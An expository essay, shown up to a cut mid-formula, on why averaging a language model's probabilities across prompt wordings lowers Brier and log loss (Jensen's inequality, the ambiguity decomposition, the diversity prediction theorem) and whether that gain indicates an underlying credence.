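# Why averaging improves the score of any noisy probabilistic predictor, and what this says about a language model's credences

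## Prompts, probabilities and scores

The probability a language model gives to a statement tends to shift with the wording of the question. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to the statement that the Danube flows through ten countries when the prompt is "Does the Danube flow through ten countries?", 0.6 when it is "Is it true that the Danube flows through ten countries?", and 0.3 when it is "True or false: the Danube flows through ten countries." The average is 0.6. Researchers often use such averages because, over many questions, they usually score better against the facts than the probabilities from a single wording. The 0.6 might be an estimate of how strongly the model believes the statement, with the effects of the three wordings partly cancelled out. It might also be only an average, which scores well for reasons that would apply to any three numbers.

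A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. In people, a credence is normally a real mental state that helps to explain what they do. Someone with a high credence in rain, for example, takes an umbrella. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that scientists who attribute credences to language models generally mean that the models literally have such states. A latent credence is a single underlying degree of belief that a model is supposed to have, which each prompt measures with error. If the model's latent credence about the Danube is 0.6, two of the prompts are off by 0.3 in opposite directions. If it is 0.85, the three results are too low on average. We can't tell from the three numbers alone which is correct, or whether the model has a latent credence at all.

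A prompt ensemble is a set of prompts that word the same question differently. The experimenter gives each prompt to the same model and combines the resulting probabilities, here by plain averaging. Each predictor in an ensemble is called a member, so the Danube example has three members.

### From tokens to a probability

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities: it raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to 1. These are probabilities for the next token, and a statement about the Danube is not a token. To get from one to the other, the experimenter asks a yes-or-no question, reads off the probabilities of the two answers and ignores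 the rest of the vocabulary:

p = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If a model puts 0.54 on "Yes", 0.36 on "No" and 0.10 on everything else, its score for "Yes" is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.6. Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, used the same method on models that take images as well as text. Their prompts asked for U (unsafe) or S (safe) as the first token of the answer, and they applied softmax to the logits of those two tokens alone.

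Keeling and Street doubt that a number obtained this way is a credence. Answers such as "sure" and "absolutely" also affirm the statement, so their probabilities can easily be added to that of "Yes". Answers such as "probably" and "unsure" are harder to handle. They express an attitude to the statement, so dropping them would be arbitrary, but there is no obvious way to combine a 12% probability of "probably" and a 70% probability of "Yes" into one figure. Two prompts that ask the same thing in different words can also produce different probabilities, so a rule that equates the credence with the output under one prompt favours that prompt for no reason. Experimenters have other methods, such as asking the model to state a percentage, or repeating a question many times and counting the answers. Both still depend on the token probabilities and add random sampling.

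Wording can change a language model's answer even when the meaning stays the same, because the network receives two paraphrases as different inputs. Each layer represents the text as a long list of numbers, called its hidden state. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) studied small open models, of up to four billion parameters, and found that the hidden states of equivalent prompts move apart rather than draw together. In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between the hidden states of two such prompts grew from near 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. When the researchers forced this distance to zero at a chosen layer, sensitivity to wording fell.

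Liu and Chu also divided the variation in the next token's logit between the question and the template (the standard phrasing around the question). In all but two small GPT-2 models, the template accounted for more of the variation. This probably overstates the template's effect on p, because a template that raises the logits of "Yes" and "No" by the same amount doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities, and so doesn't change p.

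Direct measurements of p still vary a lot with wording. Weng and colleagues gave seven models each input in 15 wordings, keeping the task and the labels fixed. The standard deviation of the 15 probabilities averaged between 0.16 and 0.30, depending on the model and the test set. The three Danube numbers are invented, but their standard deviation of just under 0.25 falls within that range. The probabilities vary less in other set-ups. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) tested a model on 24 scenarios, paraphrased without losing any information, and its probabilities stayed within a preset margin in at least 93.8% of cases.

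### Scoring a probability

A scoring rule takes a probability and an outcome and returns a number. Here the scores are losses, so lower is better. The probability a predictor gives a statement is p, and y is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false.

Brier loss = (p − y)²

Log loss = −ln p if y = 1, and −ln(1 − p) if y = 0

The Brier score is named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in a 1950 paper. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, he was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game. Machine-learning papers usually call the log loss negative log-likelihood, or NLL. The two scores differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. A forecaster who gives 0.999 to a false statement gets a Brier loss of 0.998, close to the maximum of 1, but a log loss of 6.9, and at a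 probability of exactly 1 the log loss is infinite. For that reason, *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) limits its results on the log score to forecasts that give every outcome a nonzero probability.

Both rules are proper. A proper scoring rule is one whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the probability it holds. If no other report does equally well, the rule is strictly proper. (Some of the literature, including Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, counts higher scores as better; the idea is the same with the sign reversed.) For Brier loss the proof takes two lines. A forecaster who holds probability q and reports p expects to lose

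q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only when p = q, so the expected loss is lowest there. A forecaster who holds 0.6, for example, expects a loss of 0.24 from reporting 0.6 and 0.33 from reporting 0.9. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, relies on this result to ensure that an agent cannot expect to gain by misreporting. Expected log loss is also lowest at p = q, because its slope, (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it. Distance from the outcome, |p − y|, lacks this property, since a forecaster who holds 0.6 expects a loss of 0.48 from reporting 0.6 but only 0.40 from reporting 1.

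These proofs assume a forecaster with some probability q in mind, but calculating a loss requires only a p and a y. The p can come from a meteorologist, a language model or a pair of dice. So one can apply a proper scoring rule to a model's outputs without assuming that the model holds a probability which those outputs report.

A loss also combines two properties of a forecaster's predictions, calibration and resolution. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, 80% of the statements to which a calibrated forecaster gives 0.8 are true. Resolution is how well the predictions separate true statements from false ones. Suppose 60 of 100 statements are true. A forecaster who says 0.6 every time is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, and the average Brier loss is 0.24. A second forecaster says 0.9 for half of the statements, of which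 45 are true, and 0.3 for the other half, of which 15 are true. This forecaster is also calibrated, but the loss falls to 0.15. A third forecaster sorts the statements in the same way but exaggerates, saying 1.0 and 0.2, and has a loss of 0.16.

Waghmare and Ziegel give the general form of this decomposition. The expected loss is miscalibration, minus resolution, plus an uncertainty term that depends only on how often the statements are true. For the third forecaster, the expected loss is 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.16.

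Averaging can worsen calibration while improving resolution. Vahid Yousefnia, Bölle and Metzl (2025), in *Increasing NWP Thunderstorm Predictability Using Ensemble Data and Machine Learning*, ran one neural network on 20 simulated versions of the weather over central Europe and averaged its 20 thunderstorm probabilities. The averages were less well calibrated than the single forecasts but had higher resolution, and on balance the Brier score improved. With language models, averaging can improve calibration instead. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reports that Llama 2 models were better calibrated when the samples came from many paraphrases, and that a sample from a new paraphrase added more information than another sample from one already used.

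### Convexity and Jensen's inequality

The Brier loss for a true statement falls from 1 to 0 as the probability given to the statement rises from 0 to 1. When the loss is plotted against the probability, a straight line between any two points on the curve lies above the stretch of curve between them. A function is convex if its curve never rises above such a line, so the Brier loss is convex.

Two of the Danube predictions, 0.9 and 0.3, illustrate this. Their losses are 0.01 and 0.49, so the line joining those two points on the loss curve has a height of 0.25 at its midpoint, while the curve itself is at 0.16 there. Someone who tossed a coin to choose between reporting 0.9 and 0.3 would lose 0.25 on average, while someone who reported the midpoint, 0.6, would lose 0.16. Because the curve is convex, a step away from the truth increases the loss by at least as much as an equal step towards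 it reduces the loss. Here, moving from 0.6 up to 0.9 reduces the loss by 0.15, but moving down to 0.3 increases it by 0.33.

Jensen's inequality, which the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen published in 1906, generalises this. For a convex function f and any numbers x₁ to xₙ in its range of inputs,

f((x₁ + … + xₙ)/n) ≤ (f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ))/n.

In words, the function of the average is at most the average of the function's values. To prove it for two points a and b, draw the line from (a, f(a)) to (b, f(b)). Above the midpoint (a + b)/2 the line has height (f(a) + f(b))/2. Because f is convex, the curve at that point is no higher than the line, so

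f((a + b)/2) ≤ (f(a) + f(b))/2.

The same argument works at any other point along the line, with unequal weights instead of halves, so the proof extends to more than two numbers. For example, the midpoint of 0.9 and 0.6 is 0.75, and the average of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 is two-thirds of 0.75 plus one-third of 0.3.

Brier loss and log loss are both convex in the reported probability. A smooth curve is convex if its second derivative is never negative. For Brier loss the second derivative is 2 everywhere. For log loss it is 1/p² when the statement is true and 1/(1 − p)² when it is false. The inequality therefore holds whichever way the facts turn out, and nobody has to know the answer before averaging. For the running example:

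| | Brier loss if true | Brier loss if false | Log loss if true | Log loss if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member at 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| Member at 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.511 | 0.916 |
| Member at 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1.204 | 0.357 |
| Members' average loss | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.607 | 1.192 |
| Loss of the average, 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.511 | 0.916 |

In every column, the averaged prediction's loss is lower than the members' average loss. Under Brier loss, the difference is 0.06 in both cases, which equals the variance of the three predictions by an identity called the ambiguity decomposition. But the average does not beat every member. The 0.9 prediction does better because the statement is true, the 0.3 prediction would do better if it were false, and the 0.6 prediction ties either way. The guarantee, as Mattei and Garreau (2023) state it in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All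 the Time?*, is that the ensemble does at least as well on average as a member picked at random, and never does worse than its worst member.

Averaging cannot worsen the expected score if the scoring rule is convex, whether or not the rule is proper. The distance |p − y| is convex but not proper, so a predictor can sometimes score better by reporting something other than its true probability. A few proper rules, such as the spherical score, are not convex, so this guarantee does not cover them.

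Jensen's inequality at least partly explains why the average scores better than its members typically do. Whether the improvement shows that the model has a credence about the Danube is a separate question. Keeling and Street allow that pooling a model's answers over equivalent wordings might avoid the problem of choosing a prompt, but they want an independent reason to think that the pooled figure would reflect a credence. A better score could provide that reason only if it would be less likely to occur in a model that had no credence at all.

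## The case that the gain is arithmetic

The averaging gain is the average loss of the individual predictions minus the loss of their average. Under Brier loss, this gain depends only on the values of the predictions, not on the actual outcomes or on whether a latent credence underlies the predictions. Jensen's inequality shows that the gain is never negative, and an identity from 1994 gives its exact size.

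### The ambiguity decomposition

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, studied groups of neural networks that learn the same function from examples. They pointed out that combining networks helps only if their outputs sometimes differ, since a million identical networks hold no more information than one. They then showed that the squared error of the networks' average output equals the networks' average squared error minus the variance of their outputs. They called this variance the ambiguity (it is also called dispersion), and the identity is now known as the ambiguity decomposition.

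The derivation takes a few lines. Let p₁ to pₙ be the members' probabilities for a statement, p̄ their average, and y the outcome. Each member's error splits into its distance from the average and the average's distance from the outcome:

pᵢ − y = (pᵢ − p̄) + (p̄ − y)

Squaring both sides gives

(pᵢ − y)² = (pᵢ − p̄)² + 2(pᵢ − p̄)(p̄ − y) + (p̄ − y)².

The next step is to average this over the members. The last term is the same for every member, so averaging leaves it alone. In the middle term, 2(p̄ − y) is also the same for every member, and the differences pᵢ − p̄ average to zero, because the members above the average exceed it by as much in total as the members below fall short. The middle term therefore vanishes:

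average of (pᵢ − y)² = average of (pᵢ − p̄)² + (p̄ − y)²

Moving the dispersion to the other side gives the identity:

(p̄ − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

The left side is the Brier loss of the average, and the first term on the right is the members' average Brier loss. The difference between them, the averaging gain, equals the dispersion.

The three Danube predictions, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, differ from their average by 0.3, 0 and −0.3. The squares of these differences are 0.09, 0 and 0.09, so the dispersion, which is their mean, is 0.06. This equals the gain found earlier from the losses, which was 0.22 − 0.16 if the statement is true and 0.42 − 0.36 if it is false.

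Multiplying out the squares shows why the outcome makes no difference. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), a paper on ensembles of neural networks that forecast El Niño, does this for forecasts with any number of categories. For a yes-or-no question, each member's loss is pᵢ² − 2ypᵢ + y², and the average's loss is p̄² − 2yp̄ + y². When one subtracts the average's loss from the members' average loss, the y² terms cancel, and so do the terms in 2y, because the average of the pᵢ is p̄. What remains is

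gain = average of pᵢ² − p̄²,

which contains no y at all. For the Danube it is 0.42 − 0.36 = 0.06. (With several categories, the Brier score is usually a sum over all of them. For a yes-or-no question, that convention doubles every loss and every gain.)

The identity holds even if the members are correlated, biased or inaccurate. It also holds for weighted averages if the weights sum to 1 and both terms on the right use the same weights. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) gives the identity for yes-or-no questions that several language models answer, and cites versions for other losses.

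Log loss behaves differently under a plain average of the members' probabilities. The gain is the logarithm of the ratio of the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean (the nth root of the product) of the probabilities the members gave to the actual outcome. If the Danube statement is true, those probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, their arithmetic mean is 0.6, their geometric mean is 0.5451, and the gain is about 0.096. If it is false, they are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, the means are 0.4 and 0.3037, and the gain is about 0.276. The gain is larger in the false case because one member gave the outcome only 0.1, which log loss penalises heavily. Someone who does not know whether the statement is true can calculate both gains but cannot tell which one applies.

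### The same identity for crowds

Scott Page, who studies complex systems at the University of Michigan, made the identity famous outside machine learning as the diversity prediction theorem. In Page's *Leveraging Diversity*, a set of lecture slides, it appears as "Crowd Error = Average Error − Diversity", with the formula

(c − θ)² = average of (sᵢ − θ)² − average of (sᵢ − c)².

Here sᵢ is one person's estimate, c is the crowd's average and θ is the true value. Replacing s with p, c with p̄ and θ with y gives the ambiguity decomposition.

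Page illustrates it with a crowd's guesses of an ox's weight, analysed by the statistician Francis Galton in 1907. The crowd's error was 0.6, the average individual error was 2,956.0 and the diversity was 2,955.4, all in squared pounds. A typical guess was therefore off by about 54 pounds, while the average of all the guesses was off by less than one pound.

Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, calls the result trivial and proves it from Pythagoras's theorem. In the Danube case, the members' distances from their average form the list (0.3, 0, −0.3). If the statement is true, the outcome lies 0.4 above the average, which gives the list (0.4, 0.4, 0.4). Multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the products gives 0.12 + 0 − 0.12 = 0, so the two lists are at right angles when drawn as arrows in three-dimensional space. Their squared lengths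 are 0.18 and 0.48. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared length of the triangle's longest side is the sum of these, 0.66, which is three times the members' average loss of 0.22.

### A gain that anyone can compute without the answers

The formula for the Brier gain contains no outcome, so an experimenter can calculate the gain for questions that nobody has answered. For example, the experimenter can ask a model a thousand unsolved questions, each in several wordings, and calculate the variance of the probabilities for each question. The mean of those variances is how much averaging will reduce the Brier loss when the answers come in. Krogh and Vedelsby used this property to estimate the dispersion from unlabelled data, meaning inputs without known correct outputs, and needed labelled data only for the members' own errors.

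The three Danube predictions could come from a model with a latent credence of 0.6 or from one with a latent credence of 0.85. They could also come from a model with no latent credence, in which each wording triggers a different association from the training text. Averaging lowers the Brier loss by 0.06 in all three cases, so the improvement doesn't show whether the model has a latent credence or what it is.

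Given the dispersion of the predictions, a Brier gain of exactly that size is certain whether or not the model has a latent credence. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so someone who has seen the predictions learns nothing more about latent credences from hearing that the averaged prediction scored better than the mean of the individual scores.

The dispersion between wordings could itself be evidence of a latent credence if that hypothesis made some amounts of dispersion more likely than others, but the hypothesis alone doesn't specify the size of the reading errors. If a model's credence could be read without error, every wording would produce the same probability, and averaging would not improve the score. A large gain requires large differences between wordings, which a model without a latent credence can produce just as well.

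A larger gain doesn't mean a better average. If a new wording replaces the one that gave 0.3, and the model now answers 0, the average of 0.9, 0.6 and 0 is 0.5. The dispersion, and so the gain, rises from 0.06 to 0.14. But if the statement is true, the average's loss rises too, from 0.16 to 0.25, because the members' average loss has gone up from 0.22 to 0.39.

Large gains may be most common where predictors are least reliable. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* describes what happens when inputs drift away from the networks' training data. If the members' probabilities then vary more, averaging should help more, and the paper's results for log loss follow this pattern. Krogh and Vedelsby used the dispersion as a warning sign. Because the average's squared error cannot be negative, the members' average squared error is at least as large as the dispersion, so it must be large on any input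 where the networks disagree strongly. Low dispersion does not guarantee a small error, since networks that agree can all be wrong. Krogh and Vedelsby trained five networks to imitate a square wave and, at each step, chose as the next training example whichever of 800 random inputs had the greatest dispersion. The networks learned the function better this way than from randomly chosen examples.

### Fifteen random number generators

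A useful comparison is a set of 15 random number generators, which plainly have no beliefs, one for each wording in Weng and colleagues' experiment. Each generator answers every question with a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, independently of the question and of the other generators.

If the statement is false, a generator that produces the number u has a Brier loss of u², which averages 1/3 over the range from 0 to 1. If the statement is true, the loss is (1 − u)², which also averages 1/3. Each generator therefore has an expected loss of 1/3 whether or not the statement is true.

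The average of the 15 numbers usually lies close to 0.5. Its expected loss is the squared distance from 0.5 to the outcome, which is always 0.25, plus the variance of the average. A single draw has a variance of 1/12, and averaging 15 independent draws reduces this to 1/180, or about 0.006. The average's expected loss is therefore about 0.256, and the expected gain is about 0.078. This is larger than the 0.06 gain on the Danube prompts, even though the devices contain no information about the outcome.

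Over many questions, the average also beats the best of the 15 generators. On any single question, some generator will probably be very close to the outcome, and the closest one has an expected loss of only about 0.007. But the closest generator changes from question to question, so over 1,000 questions chance differences mostly even out. The luckiest generator would typically finish with a loss of about 0.32, far above the 0.256 for the averaged forecast. So even if a prompt ensemble outscores every one of its prompts over a long test, that does not show that a credence underlies their answers, because averaging 15 sources of noise produces the same result.

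Each additional generator lowers the expected loss by less than the one before. The expected loss with n generators is 0.25 + 1/(12n), which is 0.278 for three and 0.251 for a hundred. It never falls below 0.25, the loss of a forecaster who always says 0.5. Averaging here only removes harmful variation, so the forecast approaches a constant with no resolution.

Unlike the generators, a model's answers to several wordings of a prompt are not independent. They come from one network and will normally move together to some extent, which lowers their dispersion and hence the gain. If all 15 generators copied one number, the gain would be zero. Dependence changes the size of the gain, but the gain is still arithmetic. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), the technical report on an AI system that predicts real events, justifies averaging by Jensen's inequality and recommends combining many independent forecasts.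 Independence helps keep the forecasts dispersed, but the inequality holds without it. In the system's tests, the mean, the trimmed mean and the median of ten forecasts all scored substantially better than one forecast picked at random.

### When the average beats a particular member

The identity also settles when an average beats a given member. Write L for the members' average loss, D for the dispersion and Lₖ for the loss of member k. The average's loss is L − D, so the average does better than member k if L − D < Lₖ, which is the same as

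L − Lₖ < D.

The left side is member k's advantage over the members' average loss. Member k scores worse than the averaged forecast if this advantage is smaller than the dispersion, and better if it is larger.

If the Danube statement is true, the 0.9 prediction has an advantage of 0.22 − 0.01 = 0.21, which exceeds the dispersion of 0.06, so it beats the averaged prediction. The 0.6 prediction has an advantage of exactly 0.06 and ties. The 0.3 prediction has a higher loss than the members' average loss, so it has no advantage and does worse than the averaged prediction.

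The condition also applies to totals over many questions, with each quantity averaged across them. No generator has a long-run advantage over the others, so any dispersion is enough for the average to beat them all. Prompts can differ more in quality. Suppose one of 15 prompts has a Brier loss of 0.10 over a long test and the other 14 each have 0.20. The members' average loss is then 0.193, and the good prompt has an advantage of 0.093. With a dispersion of 0.06, the average's loss would be 0.133, and the experimenter would do better to use the good prompt alone. If instead every prompt had a loss between 0.18 and 0.20, a dispersion of just over 0.02 would be enough for the average to beat them all. Whether an ensemble beats its best member therefore depends on how much the members disagree relative to how much they differ in quality.

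An average can even score worse than most of its members. *Wisdom of crowds* (Reia and Fontanari, 2020) reports an experiment in which the crowd's estimate was worse than those of about 85% of the individuals. A few very bad estimates are enough to produce this. If nine predictors give a true statement 0.9 and a tenth gives it 0, the average is 0.81 and its loss is 0.036. Nine of the members have a loss of only 0.01, but the tenth has a loss of 1, so the members' average loss is 0.109. A member picked at random would probably do better than the average prediction, but would have a higher expected loss because of the one in ten chance of picking the tenth member.

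The guarantee applies to a comparison with a member drawn at random, where every member is equally likely to be drawn. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) define the wisdom of a crowd as the expected difference between an individual's error and the crowd's. They show that the simple average may fail this test when some individuals are more likely to be picked than others, for instance because they are known to be skilled. An experimenter who has already tested several prompts on questions with known answers is in that position. The fair comparison is then with the prompt that did best in the trial, and the identity does not guarantee that the average will do at least as well as that prompt.

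### What the critics of crowd wisdom argued

Economists, philosophers and mathematicians have argued about these results for decades. The works of Charles Manski, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Álvaro Romaniega are especially useful here. These works are about groups of people, not the credences of language models, so applying their arguments to a single model under many prompts is an extension. The algebra carries over unchanged because it holds for any list of numbers, but the three authors did not draw the conclusion about credences.

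In *When consensus choice dominates individualism* (2010), the economist Manski studies collective choice among people who share an aim but choose different actions because they do not know some fact. In one of his examples, farmers with equal-sized farms must decide how much to plant before they know the price of the crop. If profit is a concave function of the amount planted (the mirror image of a convex loss), and every farmer plants the average of the amounts they would have chosen separately, their average profit is at least as high as it would have been with the separate choices, whatever the price turns out to be.

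Manski's result holds whatever the decision-makers believe. Some may hold full probability distributions, some incomplete ones, and some no beliefs at all. He does not address credences more directly than this. But if averaging helps in a population that includes agents without beliefs, the benefit alone cannot show that beliefs are present.

Manski then turns to forecasting, where many studies had found that the mean forecast was more accurate than the individual forecasts behind it. Researchers had suggested various explanations, but Manski thinks the pattern simply follows from Jensen's inequality. Statisticians had known the underlying result since at least 1950, and the economist Stephen McNees had complained in 1992 that forecasting researchers overlooked it. Manski also cites a 2006 experiment by Richard Larrick and Jack Soll in which most of the student subjects did not understand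 the principle. In a later paper on how to interpret point predictions, he questions the habit of using one combined prediction to summarise the beliefs of several forecasters, since the mean of a divided group may be a belief that nobody in the group holds. Similarly, an average of 0.6 across prompts might not correspond to any state of the model.

In *The Error of Crowds*, Yudkowsky (2007) argued that averaging reduces the mean squared error only because squared error is convex, and asked what would follow from a concave loss. One such loss is the square root of the distance from the truth. If the Danube statement is true, the three predictions then have losses of 0.316, 0.632 and 0.837, which average 0.595. Their average prediction has a loss of 0.632, so averaging makes the result worse. Yet nobody would respond to such a loss by refusing to hear other people's views. Yudkowsky concluded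 that sharing reasons with others is a different activity from averaging numbers, and doubted that Jensen's inequality is relevant to it.

This argument matters more for explaining the gain than as an objection to averaging, since forecasters have good reasons to choose Brier and log loss, and both are convex. If averaging the same three predictions improves the score under one loss and worsens it under another, the improvement depends on the loss as well as on the predictors. Whether a latent credence exists would not depend on the choice of loss.

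Romaniega was criticizing the use of Page's work in political theory, above all by Hélène Landemore, who drew on it to argue that democracies make good decisions. By the diversity prediction theorem, crowd error equals average error minus diversity. Romaniega's main complaint is that people read this as if average error and diversity could vary separately, so that more diversity must lower crowd error. Both terms depend on the same estimates, and a change that increases diversity will generally alter the average error as well. In his example with two estimates and a true value of 0.5, diversity rises from 0.04 to 0.14, yet the crowd's squared error grows from about 0.0025 to about 0.106. By the theorem, the average error must have risen from about 0.04 to about 0.25. The new wording that took the Danube prediction from 0.3 to 0 had the same effect on a smaller scale.

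Romaniega also points out an asymmetry between lowering the average error and raising diversity. The crowd's error can never exceed the average error, so lowering the average error lowers the upper limit on the crowd's error. Raising diversity doesn't by itself lower that limit, and enough extra diversity raises it, because the average error can't be smaller than the diversity.

Experiments on people also fail to show the reliable benefit from diversity that the misreading predicts. *Prediction Diversity and Selective Attention in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Nobre and Fontanari, 2020) reports three experiments in which people guessed the number of candies in a jar, the length of a strip of paper and the number of pages in a book. In all three, the collective estimate was better than most of the individual ones, but diversity had no significant correlation with collective error. The researchers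 describe this as a disagreement with the theorem, but it is better described as a disagreement with the common reading of the theorem, because no data could contradict an algebraic identity. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Reia and Fontanari, 2026) also reports forecasting data in which a greater spread went together with a larger collective error.

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, which compares 15 language models on 94 test items, avoids Page's theorem for this reason. It bases its measure of diversity on how weakly the models' errors correlate across items, which can be measured separately from the spread of predictions on one item. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* instead links the identity to a test that removes one model from the pool and measures how much worse the best remaining team performs. The paper attributes a large drop to the removed model's contribution to diversity, but removing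 an accurate model also raises the pool's average loss, so the test measures the combined effect of both.

### Page's reply, and what the identity leaves unexplained

Page himself has made this mistake at least once. Romaniega quotes a University of Michigan lecture in which Page told students that a large crowd error requires both a large average error and low diversity. The second requirement does not follow. In Romaniega's example, the crowd's error is large, at 0.106, and the diversity is even larger, at 0.14.

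But Romaniega also quotes a correct passage from Page's book *The Diversity Bonus*, about choosing three students from a class to make a joint prediction. Page writes that choosing the three most accurate ignores diversity, and that choosing the three most diverse "makes even less sense", because a very diverse group must have an average error even higher than its diversity. He recommends the group whose diversity comes closest to its average error, since the difference between the two is the group's error. On this reading, the theorem is an arithmetic identity. It shows which two quantities matter but does not imply that either can change while the other stays fixed.

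The best defence of Page's wider programme is that he and his colleagues went on to study what the arithmetic leaves out. Hong, Page and Riolo (2012), in *Incentives, Information, and Emergent Collective Accuracy*, observe that existing theorems give conditions under which a crowd is accurate but don't explain how those conditions arise. They built a simulation in which each agent predicts whether an outcome is good or bad from a few of its many attributes, and the group decides by majority vote. Some agents received a fixed reward for each correct prediction, while others received a market-like reward that was larger when fewer agents were right. Some learned alone, and others could copy more successful agents.

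Market-like rewards combined with solitary learning produced the most accurate groups and the least accurate individuals. An agent that earns more for being right when others are wrong has a reason to look at attributes that others neglect, even if those attributes are less informative. The groups did well because their agents made mistakes on different cases, and Hong and colleagues traced this diversity to the rewards, which had led the agents to use different attributes. They based this causal explanation on how the agents learned, and could not have derived it from the diversity prediction theorem.

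There are likewise several possible reasons why a language model gave 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 for three wordings of the same question. The three numbers might be noisy readings of one credence. The wordings might also lead the network to draw on different parts of what it learned, or one template might favour the word "Yes". The dispersion is 0.06 whichever explanation is correct.

The identity explains how much averaging gains, but not how accurate the average is. In Galton's case, the average squared error was 2,956.0 and the diversity was 2,955.4, so the crowd's squared error was only 0.6. The first two numbers were almost equal because the guesses scattered about evenly on both sides of the ox's true weight. Had everyone guessed 50 pounds more, the diversity, and so the gain from averaging, would still have been 2,955.4, but the average squared error would have been about 5,450 and the crowd's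 about 2,500.

The same is true of probabilities. On a balanced set of true and false statements, the average of the 15 generators has a Brier loss of 0.256. A language model whose averaged answers have a loss of 0.10 could have the same dispersion. Averaging would then reduce the loss by 0.078 in both cases, from an average of 0.178 for the model's individual answers and 0.333 for the individual generators. To reach 0.10, the model's probabilities must on the whole be higher for true statements than for false ones, and averaging cannot create that difference in numbers generated without regard to the question.

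## The case that the gain points to an underlying credence

The arithmetic of averaging does not explain why a language model's probabilities tend to be higher for true statements than for false ones. One explanation is that the model has a credence in each statement, formed from its training text, and that these credences roughly follow the facts. Asking a question in several wordings is then like measuring the temperature of a bath with several slightly inaccurate thermometers. The readings differ, but their average is usually closer to the true temperature than a single reading is.

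Let c be the credence and pₖ the probability the model gives under wording k. Then

pₖ = c + eₖ,

where eₖ is the error that comes with the wording. If the model's credence about the Danube is 0.6, the errors cancel exactly. Normally they would cancel only in part. If the errors are independent, with a mean of zero and a variance of σ², the expected squared distance from c is σ² for one wording and σ²/n for the average of n wordings. With a standard deviation of 0.25, which is within the range that Weng and colleagues measured, one reading typically misses the credence by 0.25 and the average of 15 readings misses it by about 0.065.

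If the errors are also unrelated to whether the statement is true, the expected Brier loss of the average is the credence's own loss plus σ²/n, so each added wording brings the expected loss closer to that of the credence. On this account, the average scores well because it is close to an accurate credence.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested a more elaborate version of this model. They gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three fields: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social-science experiments. Each model answered 16 prompts about every case. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet at given odds. The researchers assumed that all 16 answers depended on one hidden number between 0 and 1, estimated it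 from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. Smolin and Wilder conclude that "belief" is a useful description of how these models behave, but they allow that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything.

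Proponents of an underlying credence cite as evidence that a model's answers to some prompts predict its answers to others. This evidence does not depend on an averaging gain, and whether the gain adds to it depends on what the equation assumes.

### What the equation assumes about the errors

The equation assumes that c stays the same while the wording changes. This may be nearly true for ordinary paraphrases. But in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, the share of cases in which the probabilities stayed within the preset margin fell to between 70.8% and 81.3% when the prompt gave the same information but put the evidence first. The assumption may also fail for models that reason before they answer. Smolin and Wilder had two models write five pieces of reasoning about a case, then asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half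 of the variance in the probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. If these models have credences, they may form a new one each time they reason about a case.

The errors must also average to zero. If every prompt in the set pushes the model 0.1 towards "Yes", adding more prompts brings the average closer to c + 0.1, not to c. Errors are unlikely to average to zero when c is near 0 or 1. If c is 0.95, for example, a reading can be at most 0.05 too high but as much as 0.95 too low, so the average will tend to fall below c.

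*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) uses an equation of the same form to separate effects that change with the wording from effects that persist. Potash asked seven models for the probability of an event, and separately for other probabilities that together determine it. For example, the probability that a factory will close can be calculated from the probability that a newspaper is reliable and the probabilities of closure if it is and if it isn't. He measured the gap between the direct and calculated answers in log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)), and repeated some questions in three wordings. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, and its estimated persistent gap of 0.11 was not clearly different from zero. Gemini's persistent gap was 0.28. Averaging over wordings would therefore make GLM's answers more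 consistent, but Gemini's averaged answers would still contradict one another. Either Gemini's errors do not average to zero, or its credences are inconsistent.

Errors that rise and fall together cause a similar problem. If each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the expected squared distance of the average from c is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n),

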